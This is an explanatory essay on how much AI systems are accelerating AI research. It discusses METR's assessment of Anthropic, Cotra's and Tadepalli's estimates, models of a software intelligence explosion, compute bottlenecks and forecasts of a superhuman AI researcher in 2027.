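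*AI 2027* later seemed to have underestimated the pace of AI research itself. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated capability growth at Anthropic in autumn 2026 at roughly twice the earlier rate, which put the company several months ahead of the scenario. Greenblatt had correctly doubted the fastest forecasts for 2025, but he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

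## How much of the growth comes from AI systems learning from AI?

A doubling time measures the combined effect of everything that improves AI models, so researchers need other evidence to work out how much AI systems have contributed.

### Five causes of one trend

AI models improve for at least five reasons. Developers use more computing power, human researchers find better methods, people supply better training data, models produce training data, and AI systems do some of the research.

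An AI system directly passes on what it has learned when it produces training data for another model, but not when it does research. For example, an agent passes on knowledge by writing worked solutions for the next model to train on, but not by making a training program run faster. Some work falls in between, as when Zhipu had Claude score and clean training data, because Claude's judgement influenced what the new model learned.

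Even with complete records, it can be hard to divide credit for the growth among its causes, because their effects multiply. For example, if extra chips raise a company's effective compute fourfold in one year and model-written data raises it threefold, together they raise it twelvefold.

| Way of counting | Credit for model-written data |
|---|---|
| Add the data first (1 to 3), then the chips | 2 of the 11 units gained, or 18% |
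| Add the chips first, then the data (4 to 12) | 8 of the 11 units gained, or 73% |
| Compare logarithms (log 3 / log 12) | 44% |

Logarithms give the same answer whichever cause is counted first, which makes them the natural choice for quantities that double. Using them still assumes that the two causes are independent, but a company with more chips can also have its models write more data.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

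The most detailed public attempt to identify the causes of recent progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the work. Between August and October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent over eleven weeks at the company. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

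METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
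| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Recent unreleased models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only the public models could make that argument.

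METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably helped to start it in late 2025. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1, or 40% of current progress. AI's share would be 18% if the pace rose to 1.3, and 53% if it rose to 3.

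Those shares don't measure how much AI systems teach one another, either. Developers were already training models on model output before October 2025, so METR's baseline includes whatever that contributed. METR's public figures also aren't broken down by stage of training, which might have helped separate model-written data from model-written code. People still matter a great deal in both. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

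Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's stated reason was that this evidence could help other developers. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

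The redactions matter because the public and private accounts have differed before. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

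### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must make researchers much more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only its public version. The calculation has three steps.

1. *From overall progress to training efficiency.* If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, training efficiency has to supply all the extra growth in effective compute. When efficiency accounts for a share s of the old growth, it must grow 1 + 1/s times as fast to double the total. That is 3 times as fast if s is a half and 2.5 times if it is two thirds. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.
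2. *From efficiency to labour.* Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of each. If computing power for experiments stays on its old path, labour must rise by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. *Allowing for harder discoveries.* Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce still grows at its old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the gain in labour must be about tenfold.

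Cotra compares a tenfold gain to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. This differs from having ten times as many employees, who would get in one another's way.

The second step affects the answer most. If progress is proportional to labour^a × compute^(1−a), the required gain in labour is the speed-up in efficiency raised to the power 1/a. The table leaves out the adjustment for harder discoveries.

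| Speed-up in efficiency | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 (Cotra) | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 times | 4 times | 2.7 times |
| 2.5 times | 21 times | 6.3 times | 3.7 times |
| 3 times | 39 times | 9 times | 4.8 times |

Other researchers have given lower figures. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold speed-up of labour would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. In a July note, METR staff (2026) guessed that speeding up researchers about 3.5 times would double the speed of overall research and development.

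Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, close to the calculated ten. But such reports have been unreliable. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. This spring, when Anthropic reported a gain of roughly four times with Claude Mythos Preview, Greenblatt's best guess was 1.55 times. If the staff now exaggerate by the same factor, the actual gain is less than 5 times. However, Greenblatt's guess may have been too low, because progress has since far exceeded such expectations.

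Lines of code are no better as a measure. Engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines a day in mid-2026 as in 2024, but in its July note METR gives two reasons why this increase can exceed the gain in useful work. AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same function. It may also speed people up more than twentyfold on code that is worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code and that nobody would have bothered to write before.

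Cotra's calculation also assumes that computing power for experiments keeps growing at its old rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts this because a company whose researchers become three times as productive has a strong incentive to give them three times as much computing power. Labour and compute would then both triple, so efficiency growth would triple with only three times the labour instead of nine.

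Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's model, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45. This lowers AI's share of the acceleration, measured on a logarithmic scale, from 80% to 44% (55% of 80%). METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle whether experiments got more computing power, because a company can move chips to experiments without using more of them to train its main models. But Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives, not from records of what the company did.

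The two ways of counting also suit different questions. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips only because AI had made them more productive, they wouldn't have received those chips without AI, so AI is responsible for the whole gain. Someone deciding whether a limit on research computing would slow progress needs Tadepalli's count instead.

### When does the feedback speed itself up?

AI systems that do research can build better AI systems, which then do better research. Whether this loop keeps accelerating depends on how quickly discoveries become harder to make. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analyse the question in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine a company whose AI systems do all its research on a fixed number of chips.

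Let r be the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. One doubling of quality then requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. Meanwhile, software that is twice as good provides twice as much research effort per month on the same chips. The time for each doubling therefore changes by a factor of

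2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

The factor is 0.89 for r = 1.2 and 1.19 for r = 0.8. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth doubling | 2.5 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.4 months | 4 months | 19 months |
| Time for all ten | 2.1 years | 3.3 years | 8.2 years |

When r is above 1, the model allows infinitely many doublings in a finite time, about three years in this example. No real process could do that, so the model can describe only the early part of such an explosion.

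If software efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson took software efficiency to double about every six months, a compromise between an eight-month estimate for training and a shorter one for the cost of running models. They compared this with growth in the number of human researchers and concluded that r is probably above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumed that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes r equal to 1.

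Because training efficiency is uncertain, r is too. With effort tripling each year, Epoch AI's best guess that efficiency grows tenfold a year gives r = 2.1, while the 13-month doubling time that Patel and Han's small experiments imply gives r = 0.6. We therefore can't tell from the available data whether doubling times would shrink or grow after full automation.

Today's AI systems do only part of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues add two more quantities. One is how much a better model raises research productivity, and the other is how much better software improves the model. Acceleration sustains itself, with no extra people or chips, if

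r × (productivity gain per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1.

A model gains 6.5 ECI points when effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7. With r = 1, each point must raise research productivity by at least 15%. The researchers estimate that the actual gain has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, about 60% of what is needed. But with r = 2.1, the threshold would be 7%, which the estimated gain would exceed.

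Cunningham and colleagues, who published their calibration two months before METR's assessment, call it very rough and say the gain per point has been rising. In a summary for METR (2026), two of the nine economists wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Progress could also speed up only temporarily. Suppose a training run spends half its computing on each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for that process, the run would still need half as much computing as before, and progress would stall until somebody improved the other process. Some improvements also have low limits. If chips already run a program at 50% of their maximum speed, better code can at most double the program's speed.

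### Can clever researchers do without experiments?

In Eth and Davidson's basic model, more AI labour produces more progress even if the number of chips stays the same. But real AI research depends on experiments that run on chips, and a million brilliant researchers sharing one small cluster may spend most of their time waiting to run them.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power. They collected data on wages, chip prices and staff numbers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies use much more computing per employee when computing becomes cheaper relative to wages, the two are probably good substitutes. The *elasticity of substitution* measures this. If it is above 1, labour can largely replace computing, and if it is below 1, a shortage of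 computing eventually holds research back.

Their first model used raw computing power and gave an elasticity of 2.58. Their second used the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, and gave −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Both estimates come from the same 27 data points and assume that research computing was always a third of training computing, so they leave the question open.

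Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms let each experiment use less computing power, so a company can run more of them on the same chips. This works if small experiments are good enough, but not if researchers must test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones. In that case, better algorithms raise the standard for test models just as fast, so a full-scale test that needed 1,000 chips would still need 1,000, but for a better model. Each new generation can also take months to train, which is a further obstacle.

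*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against an immediate shortage of experiments, but it doesn't show that labour can replace them, because Anthropic may have expected to have enough chips for its experiments. The details of Anthropic's bottlenecks are redacted.

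### Forecasts for 2027

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as before. That is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 = 1.74. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November had been below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

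The forecasters focus on a *superhuman AI researcher*, which roughly means that a company would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of this before 2029. All of them now expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

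| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in research judgement continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of labour gains keep growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures on automated tasks continue their trend | late 2027 |
| Research gain per ECI point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

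Several of the methods draw on the same sources (Anthropic's index, its staff's reports and METR's judgement of them), so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. An error in METR's 80% or in its twofold speed-up would shift more than one of these dates. The earliest date also depends on how the acceleration began. When the forecasters kept only runs in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the full model predicted a later arrival, because progress accelerated less steeply in those runs.

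The forecasters' earlier model failed in the opposite direction, as its predictions were too low. This is a reason to take a fast outcome seriously, but not to trust the predicted month. They say they could not work out with confidence why the model was wrong.

In September 2026, two months before METR's results, Hinton, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others shared the forecasters' concern about the feedback loop and warned about an intelligence explosion. Such an explosion would come from AI doing research, so it would not confirm that digital minds outpace humans because they share what they learn. Many copies of a single AI system that is very good at research might start it, even if models had no new way to teach one another.

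Sceptics have raised different points. Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but attributes much more of it to computing power. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration implies that the feedback was still too weak in September to sustain itself. They also warn that AI might improve faster at the narrow skills that speed up AI research than at other work. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it can't rule this out. Brinsa complains that the public has received a conclusion without most of the evidence for it.

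### What happens when researchers take the AI data away?

None of these estimates isolates how much AI systems learn from AI output. A more direct test is to train two models that differ only in whether their data include AI output. Kang and colleagues ran such a test with rewritten web pages, and Bailey and colleagues made a similar comparison for self-play.

These comparisons can show that AI-generated material caused an improvement in a particular experiment. It is much harder to estimate how much of AI progress comes from such material, partly because a one-off gain doesn't produce continuing growth. Suppose that a fivefold gain from rewriting, the low end of Kang and colleagues' result, also held for the largest models, and that training efficiency improves tenfold a year. In the year a developer adopted rewriting, it would account for log 5 / log 10, or 70%, of the efficiency gain.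 If the developer kept using rewriting the next year, it would account for none of that year's gain unless the rewriting itself improved.

Removing the AI's output can also remove information that came from elsewhere, such as the human knowledge in a rewritten page or a proof checker's verdicts on a model's attempts. The loss is then the combined value of the AI's contribution and the outside source.

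The comparison can overstate or understate the effect of AI-generated data. Deleting the data exaggerates how much a developer depends on it, because a developer who had to manage without it would probably spend more on human experts and select human text more carefully. But ordinary web text already includes some chatbot output, so comparing it with a dataset that contains even more AI text understates the total effect. Results from small experiments also may not hold for the largest models.

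Estimating how research would progress without AI requires a different experiment. A company could randomly give some teams weaker models than others and measure each team's progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a trial of this kind, and another that varies researchers' labour and computing power separately, though they expect the second to be expensive. Such trials would measure how much AI helps today's researchers, but not how much the next model learned from its predecessor's answers.

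Companies could narrow the uncertainty more easily by publishing figures they already have. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of its AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for the growth rate of training efficiency, the split of research spending, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. These figures would help separate the contribution of AI research from those of human research and extra chips. To measure what AI systems learn from one another, companies would also have to disclose how much of a model's training text and grading comes from other models, and how well the same model performs when trained without it.
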